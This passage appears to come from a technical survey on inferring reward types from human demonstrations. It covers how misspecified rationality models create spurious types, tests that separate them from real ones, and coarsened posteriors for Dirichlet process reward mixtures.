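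When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct reward. The posterior peaked at a β of about 100 for the best single demonstration but at about 1 for all twelve together, because two had come too close to the laptop. When people tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a goal that was not on the robot's list, the posterior spread over all the rewards at the lowest values of β, which was the intended warning that the list was missing something.

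It was less reliable when people started from a different position. They were still protecting their own bodies, but some of their paths also happened to stay clear of the laptop. Those demonstrations gave high confidence that the person cared about the laptop, while the rest gave low confidence in every reward. This is the closest the experiment comes to a false type. Twelve people shared one aim, but the missing feature split their demonstrations into a group that seemed to show care for the laptop and a group that no reward in the model explained well. Bobu and colleagues did not fit a mixture to these demonstrations, so we don't know how many types it would have found.

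Another test used a feature that did not match how people understood the task. The robot measured closeness to the table by adding up the distance at every point on the path, so the best path dropped the cup to table height immediately and kept it there. Most people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration did not clearly identify the reward, but all twelve together did. This shared departure from the formula made people look noisy but did not necessarily split them into separate groups.

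Bobu and colleagues also studied corrections, in which a person pushes the robot's arm while it moves. They estimated β by comparing the effort of the push with the least effort that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. A mostly sideways push is an inefficient way to bring the arm closer to the table, so it suggests that the person wants something else. In a test with twelve more people, the estimated β was significantly higher when the robot knew the relevant feature (p = 0.0017).

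In a user study, also with twelve participants, the robot then learned from corrections. Estimating β significantly reduced the gap between the robot's path and the desired one when the robot lacked the relevant feature (p = 0.001), and made no detectable difference when it had the feature. Without the feature, the robot still could not learn what people wanted, but it mainly avoided learning something false.

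The method has two limits that matter for mixtures. Bobu and colleagues warn that a more flexible set of rewards can explain almost any single demonstration, so the misfit may show only after a lot of varied data. The method also can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of choice, because a low β might mean either that the robot lacks a feature or that the person is careless.

### Repairing the list or adding a goal

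Later work mostly uses the warning to decide when to ask for help. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), a robot whose estimated β falls below a threshold asks the person to teach it the missing feature. The person moves the robot's arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for instance from above the laptop to a safe distance away. A neural network learns the feature from several such movements, and the robot adds it to its list of features. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) keeps the threshold test.

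*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that helps a person steer an arm toward one of several known goals. If β is low for all of them, the robot hands over control, asks for demonstrations and learns a new goal. This is much closer to opening a new type than adding a feature is. It makes sense when the person wants something new, but the noise example shows how it could go wrong when the robot's list of features is incomplete.

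Zurek and colleagues also found a problem with relying on posterior probabilities. In one test, the arm moved toward a goal that was missing from the robot's model. The probability of one of the two modeled goals quickly rose to 1 because it fit less badly than the other, though the estimated β stayed low for both. Similarly, a probability near 1 that a demonstrator belongs to a particular reward type shows only that the other types fit worse.

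*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature its own β. Its example is a person who concentrates on keeping a cup upright and pays little attention to a nearby laptop. The person's choices depend only on the product of a feature's β and its weight, so the robot can't infer from them whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or cares but was focused on the cup. The robot looks for features that vary widely across demonstrations, compares the variation with simulated cases, and asks the person for demonstrations given with attention to those features. It recovered rewards better with these targeted requests than with random ones.

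But Merker and colleagues start from a list of candidate features, so their robot can notice that the laptop was neglected only if the laptop is already on the list. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which extends the approach to comparisons between options, has the same restriction. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) tries to teach the robot features it doesn't know. The person moves an object while the robot's motion stays the same, so only that object's position can explain the feedback.

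### A new type can hide the warning

A Dirichlet process mixture can remove the signal that these methods depend on. In the example of the two groups on the short route, the pooled choices are split evenly. If we fix the length of the time weight at one, as Bobu and colleagues do, the best estimate of β for the pooled choices is zero, which is the strongest possible warning. Once the mixture divides people into two types, the estimate of β in each is 1, its true value. Each type then predicts its members' choices as well as the true reward would, so the choices give no sign that the model is missing anything.

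If the mixture fixes β and lets the weights take any length, a missing feature can show up as a type whose weights are all close to zero. That clue disappears when a second type restores the fit. The clusters may be a sign of a missing feature, as Rajasekaran and colleagues remarked, but real differences in reward produce clusters too. Testing the types in new settings, for example by moving people from noisy streets to quiet ones, can help distinguish the two causes.

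### Features that never vary

A mixture can also merge distinct groups when the list of features is complete but the data do not vary enough. If no short route in the data is noisy, people who hate noise behave like people who don't mind it, so adding noise to the list of features can't separate them.

Katupilla and Lakshminath had a version of this problem. Their model had sixteen features, which described the colours of the nearest and second-nearest objects to each cell of the grid. Because the default grid contained no blue objects, the demonstrator who liked blue and avoided red could show only the avoidance of red. That was enough to distinguish this demonstrator from one who liked red, but it was no longer enough when they added a third, who liked black and avoided green. The sampler kept three types but assigned many trajectories to the wrong one. Agreement with the true grouping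 was 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and changing α did not improve it.

The missing colour was only part of the explanation. Katupilla and Lakshminath tried twenty more random grids and found just one with red, blue and black objects. On that grid, agreement fell to 0.48. The sampler kept merging the demonstrators who liked blue with those who liked black, whose paths overlapped. Having every relevant object on the grid helps, but the objects must also be placed so that people with different rewards go to different places. The sampler may therefore find too few groups because of the grid, even when the demonstrators' rewards differ.

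### Hidden context in preference learning

The same problems arise when developers train language models on human preferences. An annotator sees two responses to a prompt and picks the better one, and a reward model learns from many such choices, usually with the same softmax formula. Hidden context is anything that affects the annotators' choices but is missing from the model's data. It may be a lasting difference in values or how an annotator imagines the answer would be used.

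Several recent methods divide preferences into groups, but they use different units:

- *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) assigns each annotator to a group.
- *MiCRo* (2025) assigns each comparison to one of K groups, whose shares depend on the prompt. The researchers set K by hand.
- *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) groups comparisons by the text of the prompt and responses, and also fixes the number of groups.

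Grouping by text could easily separate medical questions from jokes, even if every annotator had the same values. The groups would then reflect topics rather than kinds of people. Grouping by annotator avoids this if everyone sees a similar mix of prompts, but not if some annotators mostly see medical questions and others mostly see jokes.

None of this work seems to measure how the number of groups changes when researchers remove a relevant feature or piece of context. That experiment would be fairly simple to run on data with known annotators and would be the most direct test of the argument here.

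Even the disagreement between annotators may be partly an artefact. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether opposite choices come from lasting differences between people or from forcing them to choose when they would rather declare a tie. Two annotators who see no difference between two responses will disagree half the time if they have to choose and each picks at random.

Conversely, differences between people can look like effects of context. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021) examines cases where different people face different sets of options. In two data sets, a standard choice model fit far better when how much people liked each option could depend on the other options available. Once the model included characteristics of the people choosing, the improvement was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08 and p = 0.36). In a third data set, of hotel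 bookings, the effect of the other options remained significant after a similar adjustment.

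## How can a spurious type be told from a real one?

When a mixture finds two reward types, a good fit doesn't show that their members want different things, because false types improve the fit too. But different modeling errors produce different patterns. For instance, differences in attention change the size of the reward weights, while a missing feature ties each type to particular circumstances. A researcher can check for such patterns in existing data in several ways, but the most informative check needs new data from the same people in a changed environment.

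### The direction of the weights

A quick check is to scale each type's reward weights to length one and measure the angle between two types' weights. If the angle is close to zero, people of both types want the same things in nearly the same proportions, and their weights differ mainly in size. This is evidence against treating the types as different tastes, but it doesn't show whether people with larger weights care more or just choose more carefully. Because the weights are uncertain, the researcher should compute the angle for many samples from the posterior.

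Two types can have a large angle between their reward weights and still behave identically, because of potential shaping. Suppose one type has a weight of 1 on reaching a square, and another has that weight plus the side street's weights of 9.5 and −10. The angle between them is 86 degrees, but they behave identically at γ = 0.95. It is safer to compare the behavior the rewards predict over a range of situations.

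The check also misses false types whose weights point in different directions. The coffee and walking types that came from normalising are 90 degrees apart, and the time-saving and time-wasting types that came from unrecorded noise are 180 degrees apart.

### Larger samples

A wrong likelihood can make the number of types found rise with the sample size, so a researcher can test for this by refitting the mixture to larger and larger samples. In their experiments, Cai and colleagues used nested samples, each containing all the data in the one before. With 800 demonstrators, a researcher might fit 50, 100, 200, 400 and then all 800.

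If the number of types rises as the sample grows, some of them may be spurious, but the rise can have other causes. Larger samples are more likely to include rare real types. A type that includes 1% of people is absent from 61% of random samples of fifty, but from fewer than 1% of samples of 500. A Dirichlet process with a fixed α also keeps adding small types even when its likelihood is right. A large type that keeps splitting into pieces, each with a substantial share of the people, is stronger evidence that the types are spurious.

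If the number of types stays the same as the observer adds more people, that is weak evidence that the types are real. The people who started three and six steps from the large goal produce two false types however many of them the observer adds. Growing evidence for a particular type doesn't show that it is real either, because the evidence for false types also grows.

### Other rationality models

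The researcher can also refit the mixture over a grid of values for β and γ and several lists of features, recording which demonstrators share a type each time. A type passes this check if most of its members stay together. Each setting needs several runs from different starting groupings, because a fault in the sampler could otherwise make a type appear or vanish.

Changing β for every demonstrator should have little effect on the number of types found if the weights are free and the researcher rescales the base measure to match. If the number does change, the planning rule or a limit on the weights is probably responsible. Changing γ is more informative. The table shows what the observer would infer about the two groups at different distances, with the small goal fixed at 1.

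| Assumed γ | Large goal's value, three-step group | Large goal's value, six-step group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 | 3.61 |
| 0.8 (correct) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.54 | 1.17 |
| 0.95 | 1.37 | 0.92 |

The disagreement disappears at γ = 0.8 and reverses below it, which is strong evidence that the two types are spurious. A real difference would be more stable. If both groups stood three steps away and valued the large goal at 2 and 1.5, the inferred values would be 1.37 and 1.07 at γ = 0.95, and 2.69 and 1.95 at γ = 0.7. The first group's inferred value would be higher at every setting.

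A type that vanishes at some setting on the grid may still be real, because a bad setting can merge real types, as a β of 0.3 did for the people choosing between A and B. For the type to be judged spurious, the setting without it should also predict choices at least as well as the setting with it, preferably choices held out of the fit. The two-distance example meets this condition, since one type at γ = 0.8 fits better than two at γ = 0.95.

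The grid covers only errors that somebody thought of. If nobody recorded the noise on the short route, no value of β or γ will remove the time-wasting type.

### Simulated choices

Another check, called a posterior predictive check, is to simulate people from each type and compare their choices with those of its real members. It works well on the people who all mildly preferred A but whom an observer with β = 3 sorted into "prefers A" and "indifferent". If each person goes to the better-fitting type, the members of "indifferent" choose A 68% of the time rather than the predicted 50%, and the members of "prefers A" choose it 84% of the time rather than the predicted 95%.

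To tell a spurious type from a real one, the researcher should compare the model's predictions with the spread between people and the order of their choices, as well as with the averages. The people who alternated between the café and the library match the predicted average exactly, but their totals over twenty mornings don't vary at all, whereas the model predicts a standard deviation of 2.2 visits. The researcher should also sort the simulated people in the same way as the real ones, because sorting people by their choices itself pushes the groups' averages apart.

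A mismatch shows that the model is wrong for a type's members, but not whether they want something different. The check also misses false types that fit perfectly. Each of the two types at γ = 0.95 reproduces its own group's choices exactly, as do the types that seem to like saving or wasting time.

### Membership and circumstances

In those cases, a spurious type can be detected by looking at who belongs to it. Suppose there are ten people at each of two distances, and the two types separate them exactly by distance. A random division into two groups of ten would do so only about once in 92,000 tries. A researcher can test whether membership is predicted by anything on record, such as starting point, available options, day or weather. If such circumstances predict it well, the type is doubtful.

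This check misses circumstances that nobody recorded. It can also cast doubt on a real type, because people choose many of their circumstances. People who hate noise may move to quiet streets, so the street will predict a real difference in preferences. Assigning people to circumstances at random removes this ambiguity.

### Repeating the measurement

Some false types arise purely by chance. If the people who mildly preferred A each made another twenty choices, 34% would again look like "prefers A", but they would mostly be different people. 55% of people would get the same label both times, which is no more than chance would produce. Low agreement between sessions is evidence against a type, unless there is good reason to think people changed their minds.

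High agreement shows that something lasting separates the groups, but it could be attention, patience or a long commute. Repeating the measurement under the same conditions cannot distinguish these from a difference in reward. If conditions change, each person's behavior can be compared across them. The couriers would all change type between Sunday and Monday, which would point to the day as the cause.

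### Exchanging the distances

A type that reflects a reward should still predict its members' choices when distances or options change, while one that reflects an effect of their circumstances should not. To test the two-distance types, the researcher keeps each person's type and inferred reward but places the first group six steps from the large goal and the second group three steps from it. Everyone still values the large goal at 2 and has γ = 0.8, while the observer still assumes γ = 0.95.

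| Group | New distance | Prediction from its type | Prediction from a single type | Actual share choosing the large goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 steps | 57% | 40% | 20% |
| Second | 3 steps | 31% | 58% | 75% |

The two types predict that the first group will still choose the large goal more often after the exchange, but the second group now does so. Two types fitted the choices made before the exchange better than one type did. Over twenty new choices per person, they do worse than one type by 5.5 nats per person, so a handful of people would be enough to show that the two types are spurious.

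The exchange works even if the researcher doesn't know what is missing from the model. If people from the quiet and noisy routes changed places, those who seemed to like saving time would start avoiding the short route, whether or not anyone had thought to measure noise.

After the environment changes, a reward type should predict behaviour better than a baseline which assumes that people will carry on as before. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a reward can fit behaviour perfectly and still contain only this baseline prediction. If the reward for each action is the log of the probability that a person takes it, softmax choice with β = 1 returns exactly those probabilities. The soft value of every state is then log 1, or 0, so future rewards don't affect the choice, and the predictions stay the same however the environment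 changes. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives a worked example in which copying an expert's old policy into a new environment could produce meaningless behaviour.

### What a failed or successful transfer means

A failed prediction does not prove that the types are false. Suppose two groups really value the large goal at 2 and 1.5, and the researcher observes both at three steps before moving both to six. With γ wrongly set at 0.95, the model predicts that the first group will choose the large goal 57% of the time and the second group 31%. The actual shares are 20% and 12%. Both predictions are much too high, but the first group still chooses the large goal more often than the second, as predicted.

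The researcher should check whether the groups still differ when they face the same situation, as well as whether the predictions are accurate. If the types are spurious, the difference disappears when both groups choose from the same distance.

Even with a correct rationality model, a learned reward can fail to transfer to a new environment. Suppose a road is clear half the time and jammed half the time. A driver who gets 4 from a clear road and −2 from a jam has the same average reward as one who gets 1 either way, so they behave alike. If roadworks make jams nine times as likely as clear runs, the first driver's average falls to −1.4 while the second's stays at 1. Skalse and Abate prove that, under the standard behavioural models, a reward learned in one environment is not guaranteed to work in another with different transition probabilities or a different discount factor, however small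 the change. In the worst case, the learned reward ranks policies in the reverse of the true reward's order. A base measure that favours small weights should make such extreme cases rare, as it does for a slightly wrong γ.

A spurious type can also pass the transfer test. Suppose people differ only in attention, and the mixture gives the careful ones larger reward weights. Under the Boltzmann model, these weights predict their choices correctly in every new environment. The transfer test therefore cannot detect spurious types whose weights differ only in scale, but they can be found by comparing the directions of the weights.

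An exchange also tests only distances that the model has already fitted. With γ = 0.95 and both values free, a single type with the wrong reward fits both groups and so passes the test. Only a new pair of distances, such as six and eleven steps, would show that the reward is wrong.

### Choosing the change

Some changes are much more informative than others. If the researcher moves both goals five steps farther from the first group, that group's type predicts a share of 70%, while the true share is 59%. This change provides about a tenth as much evidence per choice as the exchange.

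Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, develop a method for choosing the environments in which an expert gives demonstrations. For each environment, they calculate how strongly the best policy responds to a change in each direction of the reward weights. Directions with no effect on behaviour cannot be learned there, however many demonstrations the expert gives. The method first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the one that would reveal most about the directions that are still uncertain. In their experiments, it produced an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the other methods.

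Their method is designed for one expert and assumes that reward is linear in known features and that β is known. If β is wrong, the guarantees hold with an additional error that depends on how far the expert is from optimal. Testing types would require adapting the method to choose the environment where the predictions from one shared reward differ most from those from two separate rewards.

Observing people in more than one environment also narrows down the reward itself. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities can determine the reward up to a constant. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's result, which concerns a reward learned in a single environment. But determining the reward this way requires the researcher to know how people plan.

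### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that inferring a person's reward requires an assumption about how the person plans. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is any rule, rational or not, that turns a reward into a policy. They suppose that an observer already knows the person's policy in every state, so further observation adds nothing. The observer must still work out which planner and reward produced that policy.

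Any reward is possible, because for any reward there is a planner that ignores it and returns the observed policy. If a man always turns left at the corner, at least three absurd explanations fit perfectly:

- He wants nothing, and his planner turns left regardless.
- He gets a reward of 1 for whatever he in fact does, and takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- He gets a reward of −1 for whatever he in fact does, and takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

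The sensible explanation is that he likes coffee and plans well, but the same behavior also fits the explanation that he hates coffee and reliably does the opposite of what would serve him.

Preferring the simplest explanation does little to rule out the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that outputs them. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each absurd explanation adds only a little code to the policy, so they are all close to the simplest possible. The mirror image takes about as much code as the original, since it only reverses two signs.

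They argue that the sensible explanation is probably more complex, because it has to specify how far each choice falls short of what the person wants. For example, it would have to include how much an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it affects what they pay for wine less. This is a conjecture, and the result also depends on the programming language, because someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is a one-character program. But the mirror-image problem does not depend on the conjecture, and in any ordinary language simplicity gives no reason to conclude that someone likes coffee rather than hates it.

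Their paper concerns one person, but its result also applies to counting types. If K groups behave in K different ways, either one planner with K rewards or K planners with one shared reward can explain their behaviour. Behaviour alone therefore cannot determine the number of reward types, even with unlimited data. A Dirichlet process mixture gives a number of types because the researcher has already chosen the planner.

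New environments alone don't remove the problem. After the exchange of distances, someone could still defend the two false types by claiming that people's planners change with distance, because the exchange refutes only the combination of those two rewards with the assumed planner. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post by one of the paper's two authors, notes that if two theories always make the same predictions, no data will ever change their relative probability. Which theory is right then doesn't matter for prediction, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know how many different things people want.

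### Assumptions and outside evidence

People constantly judge what others want and when others are making mistakes, and their judgments often agree. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few will be enough.

The fairly weak assumption that two groups share a planner is very useful for comparing types. Under this assumption, if the groups behave differently in the same situation, their rewards must differ. This holds even if the researcher has β and γ wrong, so the assumption is much less demanding than a complete rationality model. The assumption fails when the groups differ in attention or patience, and the researcher has to look for those differences separately.

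Exchanging the distances is therefore more useful than the checks that reuse the original data. Comparing directions, enlarging the sample and refitting can show that a model is inconsistent or fragile, but these checks add no information about how people plan. Repeating the measurement under the same conditions mostly reduces noise. Putting the groups in the same situation removes one rival explanation, and random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed beforehand.

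Armstrong and Mindermann give a poker example in which changing the situation would help. Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and think that her cards are probably better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his confidence that he will. These opposite rewards lead to the same call. If Alice knew Bob's cards, an observer could tell from her choice which she wanted, on the ordinary assumption that she acts to get it. Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest examining the procedure that produces the choice. If Alice were a program, an observer could check in its code whether it calls when its chance of winning is high or when it is low. But the observer would still have to know what the program's variables represent, and identifying their equivalents in a human brain is harder still.

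Researchers can also study planning in tasks where they already know the reward. Rawat and Rust describe work on professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game, so researchers can infer the players' beliefs about which serves work from the serves they choose. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes training a model to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples of human behaviour where the reward is known.

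Those known rewards are hard to obtain. Chan and colleagues say they simulated irrational people partly because nobody has direct access to a real person's reward, and people's reports of their own preferences may be biased. Paying people to pursue a set goal avoids relying on their reports, but it assumes that they plan for the experimenter's goal in the same way as for their own.

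## What do coarsened and power posteriors do, and how are they run on a reward mixture?

A researcher who can't collect new data can still make the number of types less sensitive to small errors in the rationality model. Miller and Dunson do this by treating the model as only approximately right, instead of exactly right as in an ordinary posterior. In practice, their method usually multiplies the log-likelihood by a number between 0 and 1. The researcher has to decide how large an error to tolerate, but doesn't have to know what is wrong with the model.

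### Data that are only close

Suppose the model generates an idealised data set, and the observed data are a slightly distorted version of it. An ordinary posterior conditions on the two being equal, whereas a coarsened posterior conditions on the distance between them being smaller than a tolerance R. Researchers seldom know the right tolerance, so R has an exponential prior with mean 1/c, where c is called the coarsening size. A large c means a small tolerance. Miller and Dunson write c as α, which would clash with the concentration parameter of the Dirichlet process.

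The choice of distance determines which errors the method tolerates. KL divergence suits slight errors in the shape of a distribution, which is the usual problem with a rationality model. The Wasserstein distance would work better against a few extreme observations, because moving a little probability to an outlying region does not change the distance much.

Miller and Dunson illustrate the idea with an experiment in which each trial succeeds or fails. A team wants to know whether the chance of success is one half. It is, but small faults in the procedure shift the observed rate to 0.51. As trials accumulate, the ordinary posterior probability of one half falls to zero. To tolerate shifts of about 0.02, Miller and Dunson set the mean of R to 2 × 0.02², or 0.0008, which makes c equal to 1,250. The coarsened posterior then keeps a high probability on one half, however many trials there are.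 When the observed rate is 0.56, well outside the tolerance, it rejects one half.

### From a tolerance to a power

Computing a coarsened posterior directly would mean simulating idealised data sets and comparing each with the observed one. With KL divergence there is a shortcut. Let θ stand for everything the mixture has to learn, meaning the rewards and the share of each type, and let D be the KL divergence from the true distribution of records to the one that θ predicts. An exponential R with mean 1/c exceeds D with probability exp(−cD), so for a large sample

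coarsened posterior of θ ∝ prior of θ × exp(−cD)

D is a constant minus the expected log-likelihood of one unit, and the average log-likelihood over the n observed units estimates that expectation. The constant cancels, which leaves the likelihood of the whole data set raised to the power c/n.

This power is wrong for small samples. With ten units and c = 50 it would be 5, and the data would count for more than in an ordinary posterior. The shortcut ignores the fact that the idealised data are themselves a random sample, whose frequencies scatter around the model's probabilities with a variance proportional to 1/n. The tolerance adds a variance proportional to 1/c. The total, 1/n + 1/c, is what a sample of size 1/(1/n + 1/c) would have. For n units to carry the information of that smaller sample, the power has to be

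ζ = c/(c + n) = 1/(1 + n/c)

The result is a power posterior, the prior times the likelihood raised to the power ζ. Raising a likelihood to a power below 1 is called tempering, and it makes n units count as nζ units. The table shows the effect when c = 50.

| Units observed | ζ | Effective units |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 8.3 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 25 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 40 |
| 2,000 | 0.024 | 48.8 |
| 20,000 | 0.0025 | 49.9 |

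The effective number of units, nζ, always stays below c. It replaces N in the rule that weighs a type's gain against its penalty, so the evidence for a new type levels off as the sample grows. With c = 50, a type with sixteen reward weights must gain at least 0.63 nats per person, whatever the sample size. An error worth 0.01 nats per person therefore never produces a type, although it would produce one in an ordinary posterior after about 7,100 people.

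The variance argument relies on a normal approximation and assumes that each unit has finitely many possible outcomes. In other cases the formula is an interpolation, and Miller and Dunson show that it is accurate when n is much smaller or much larger than c. In the experiment with successes and failures, the exact and approximate curves were indistinguishable. The approximation could be less accurate for demonstrations, because a record of forty steps has far more possible outcomes than any study has people, and normal approximations to frequencies work badly when most outcomes never occur.

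Tempering also makes the researcher less certain about the types that remain. If 200 people count as 40, the range of plausible values for each reward weight is about 2.2 times as wide. The posterior no longer concentrates on one answer as people are added, which is reasonable if the model is wrong, because more data from a distorted source doesn't remove the distortion. Because ζ depends on n, adding people changes the power applied to everyone's likelihood, so the researcher has to refit the mixture instead of multiplying the old posterior by the likelihood of the new people.

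### Skewed groups and blood cells

In their 2015 draft, Miller and Dunson drew data from two equally large groups with skewed distributions and fitted a mixture of up to ten normal components. They chose c = 100 because a histogram of 100 points clearly shows two groups but doesn't show their skew. They generated five data sets at each of five sizes, from 20 to 10,000 points. The ordinary posterior favoured more components as the sample grew, while the coarsened posterior strongly supported two however large the sample. The coarsened mixture fitted the data less well, since two normal curves can't reproduce the skew.

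The 2019 journal version replaces this test with groups that are normal apart from many small random bumps. One population had two groups and another had four, and the data sets had up to 20,000 points. Coarsening again favoured the true number of groups, with c at 800 and 2,000. Miller and Dunson counted only clusters with more than 2% of the points, because their samples often contained tiny extra clusters. Tempering weakens the likelihood but does not change the prior on groupings, so it does little to prevent the small surplus types that a Dirichlet process with a fixed α produces by itself. A 2% cut-off removes them from the count, but it would also remove a real type that includes 1% of people.

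Their most impressive result comes from flow cytometry, in which a machine measures several properties of thousands of blood cells. Biologists then sort the cells into populations by hand. The populations aren't normally distributed, so an ordinary mixture of normals uses several components to fit each one. In one sample of 23,377 cells, an expert found three populations, while typical draws from the ordinary posterior had thirteen clusters above the 2% threshold.

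Miller and Dunson used twelve such samples from a study of transplant patients. On the first six, they found that c = 200 best reproduced the experts' groups, and they then tested this value on the other six. They measured agreement with the experts by F-measure, where 1 is perfect agreement. The ordinary posterior scored between 0.45 and 0.62, while the coarsened posterior scored at least 0.87 on five samples and 0.67 on the sixth. On the sample of 23,377 cells, the coarsened posterior scored 0.998 with a power of only 0.0085.

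The sixth sample improved to 0.94 when they raised c to 500, so the right amount of coarsening differed even between samples from the same study. More importantly, they found c = 200 by comparing the results with expert labels, and nobody has such labels for what a crowd of demonstrators wants.

### Where the power goes in a mixture

Let w_k be the share of type k and f_k(x) the likelihood of a person's record x under that type's reward. The mixture's likelihood for this person adds up all the types, and a power posterior raises the whole sum to ζ:

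(w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + …)^ζ

The usual samplers rely on the likelihood splitting into one factor per type once each demonstrator has a type. They don't suit the power posterior, because its power is outside the sum over types and so the likelihood no longer splits. Miller and Dunson warn that assignment variables then don't seem to lead to simple updates.

A programmer might instead multiply the log-likelihood by ζ wherever it appears in the sampler. This tempers only the likelihood under the assigned type, giving f_k(x)^ζ. The sampler runs without difficulty, but summing over the possible assignments gives w₁f₁(x)^ζ + w₂f₂(x)^ζ + …. The resulting posterior is different and can behave very badly.

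Suppose that half of 200 people prefer A to B by 1, the other half prefer B to A by 1, and each person chooses between them twenty times with β = 1. The researcher assumes the correct β and allows three rewards, "prefers A", "indifferent" and "prefers B". Using the two real types fits the choices better than using "indifferent", the best single type, by 1.56 nats per person. With c = 50 and the whole sum tempered, the 200 people count as 40, so the total gain is about 62 nats and the mixture easily recovers both types.

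If only the assigned likelihood is tempered, with a power of 0.2, "indifferent" alone fits better than any mixture, however many people there are. On average, a person's own type fits 2.2 nats better than "indifferent" does, and the power reduces this gain to 0.44 nats. Dividing the population equally between two types lowers each person's log-likelihood by up to log 2, or 0.69 nats, because the prior probability of belonging to the right type is only one half. The gain is too small to make up for this. Since the power ζ falls as n grows, even groups that differ much more will eventually merge.

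Miller and Dunson avoid this with an algorithm that they call conditional coarsening. It leaves the assignments at full strength and tempers only what the sampler learns from them. They use at most twenty components, with a prior on the shares that approximates a Dirichlet process. On a reward mixture, each sweep would go as follows:

1. For each person, multiply every type's share by the untempered likelihood of the person's record under its reward, and draw a type in proportion to the results.
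2. Draw new shares, counting each member of a type as ζ of a person.
3. Update each type's reward, multiplying its members' log-likelihood by ζ and leaving the prior on the reward unchanged.

The reasoning behind conditional coarsening starts from a random subset of nζ people. An ordinary sampler run on this subset would assign each person to a group using the full likelihood and learn the rewards from the subset alone. Conditional coarsening averages this learning step over all subsets of that size, so it uses everyone's data without becoming more certain than data from nζ people would justify.

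The algorithm needs explicit shares, but Choi and Kim's sampler has none because the Chinese restaurant rule averages over them. A researcher would have to change that part of the sampler. Conditional coarsening can also get stuck with too few clusters, so Miller and Dunson occasionally split the largest clusters at random during the early sweeps. This problem is likely to matter for rewards too, since a reward drawn at random for an empty type rarely fits any demonstrator.

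Conditional coarsening only approximates the power posterior. In the tests on bumpy normal groups, Miller and Dunson compared it with a slower method that is guaranteed to converge to the power posterior. The results were similar, though conditional coarsening tended to understate uncertainty slightly.

A sampler can also temper the whole sum directly. For the skewed groups, Miller and Dunson capped the number of components at ten, proposed a change to one component at a time, and accepted or rejected it using the tempered sum. In a reward mixture, each proposed reward would require solving one planning problem and recalculating every demonstrator's likelihood under that reward. But tempering also flattens the likelihood, which lets the sampler move between groupings that would otherwise trap it. On galaxy velocity data, Miller and Dunson ran the untempered mixture for a million sweeps to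 compensate for its slower movement, and the tempered ones for 100,000.

### People, trajectories or choices

A coarsening size of 50 is hard to interpret unless the researcher says whether it refers to people or choices. Suppose 200 people make twenty choices each. If n is the number of people, c = 50 leaves 40 effective people. If n is the number of choices, 4,000, the same c gives a power of 0.012 and leaves 49 effective choices, about as many as two and a half people make.

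The derivation assumes that units are independent draws from the model. In a mixture that groups people, n should count people, who are independent, rather than choices, because one person's choices all come from the same type. If the mixture groups trajectories instead, n should count trajectories, though several trajectories from the same person are hardly independent.

A drawback of counting people is that the researcher should halve c when everyone makes twice as many choices, because the error per person doubles if the model is slightly wrong about every choice. Counting choices makes this correction automatic. With c set to 1,000 choices, the effective number of people is 40 when everyone makes twenty choices and 22 when everyone makes forty. Halving c from 50 people to 25 would give the same result.

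Miller and Dunson extend the method to regression, where the model predicts an outcome from known circumstances and the tolerance applies only to that prediction. This is the natural version for demonstrations, because a rationality model predicts what people do in a situation, not which situations they encounter. The formula for ζ stays the same.

Coarsening would change little for most published reward mixtures. Choi and Kim's highway test had nine trajectories, which would count as 7.6 with c = 50. But at the same c, the fifty drives of Rajasekaran and colleagues would count as 25, and their three odd groups as 2.5, 2 and 0.5, so coarsening might well have removed those groups. The method is mainly useful for data sets of hundreds or thousands of people.

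### Tempering is not a lower β

Tempering, which raises a choice probability to a power ζ, differs from lowering the rationality coefficient from β to ζβ. Both change the numerator from exp(βQ) to exp(ζβQ), but they change the denominator, which makes the options' probabilities add up to 1, in different ways. Lowering β recalculates the denominator from the new numerators, while tempering raises the old denominator to the power ζ.

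Suppose A is worth 1 more than B.

| Model | Log-likelihood of choosing A | Log-likelihood of choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| β = 3 | −0.05 | −3.05 |
| β = 3, tempered with ζ = 0.5 | −0.02 | −1.52 |
| β = 1.5 | −0.20 | −1.70 |

In the last two rows, A is ahead of B by the same 1.50 nats, but the tempered values correspond to "probabilities" of 0.98 and 0.22, which add up to 1.19, so they aren't a prediction of what anyone will choose. Miller and Dunson point out that, in general, rescaling a tempered likelihood to add up to 1 produces an ordinary model with one more parameter, and they don't expect such a model to be robust. For softmax choices, the rescaled model is the one with the lower β.

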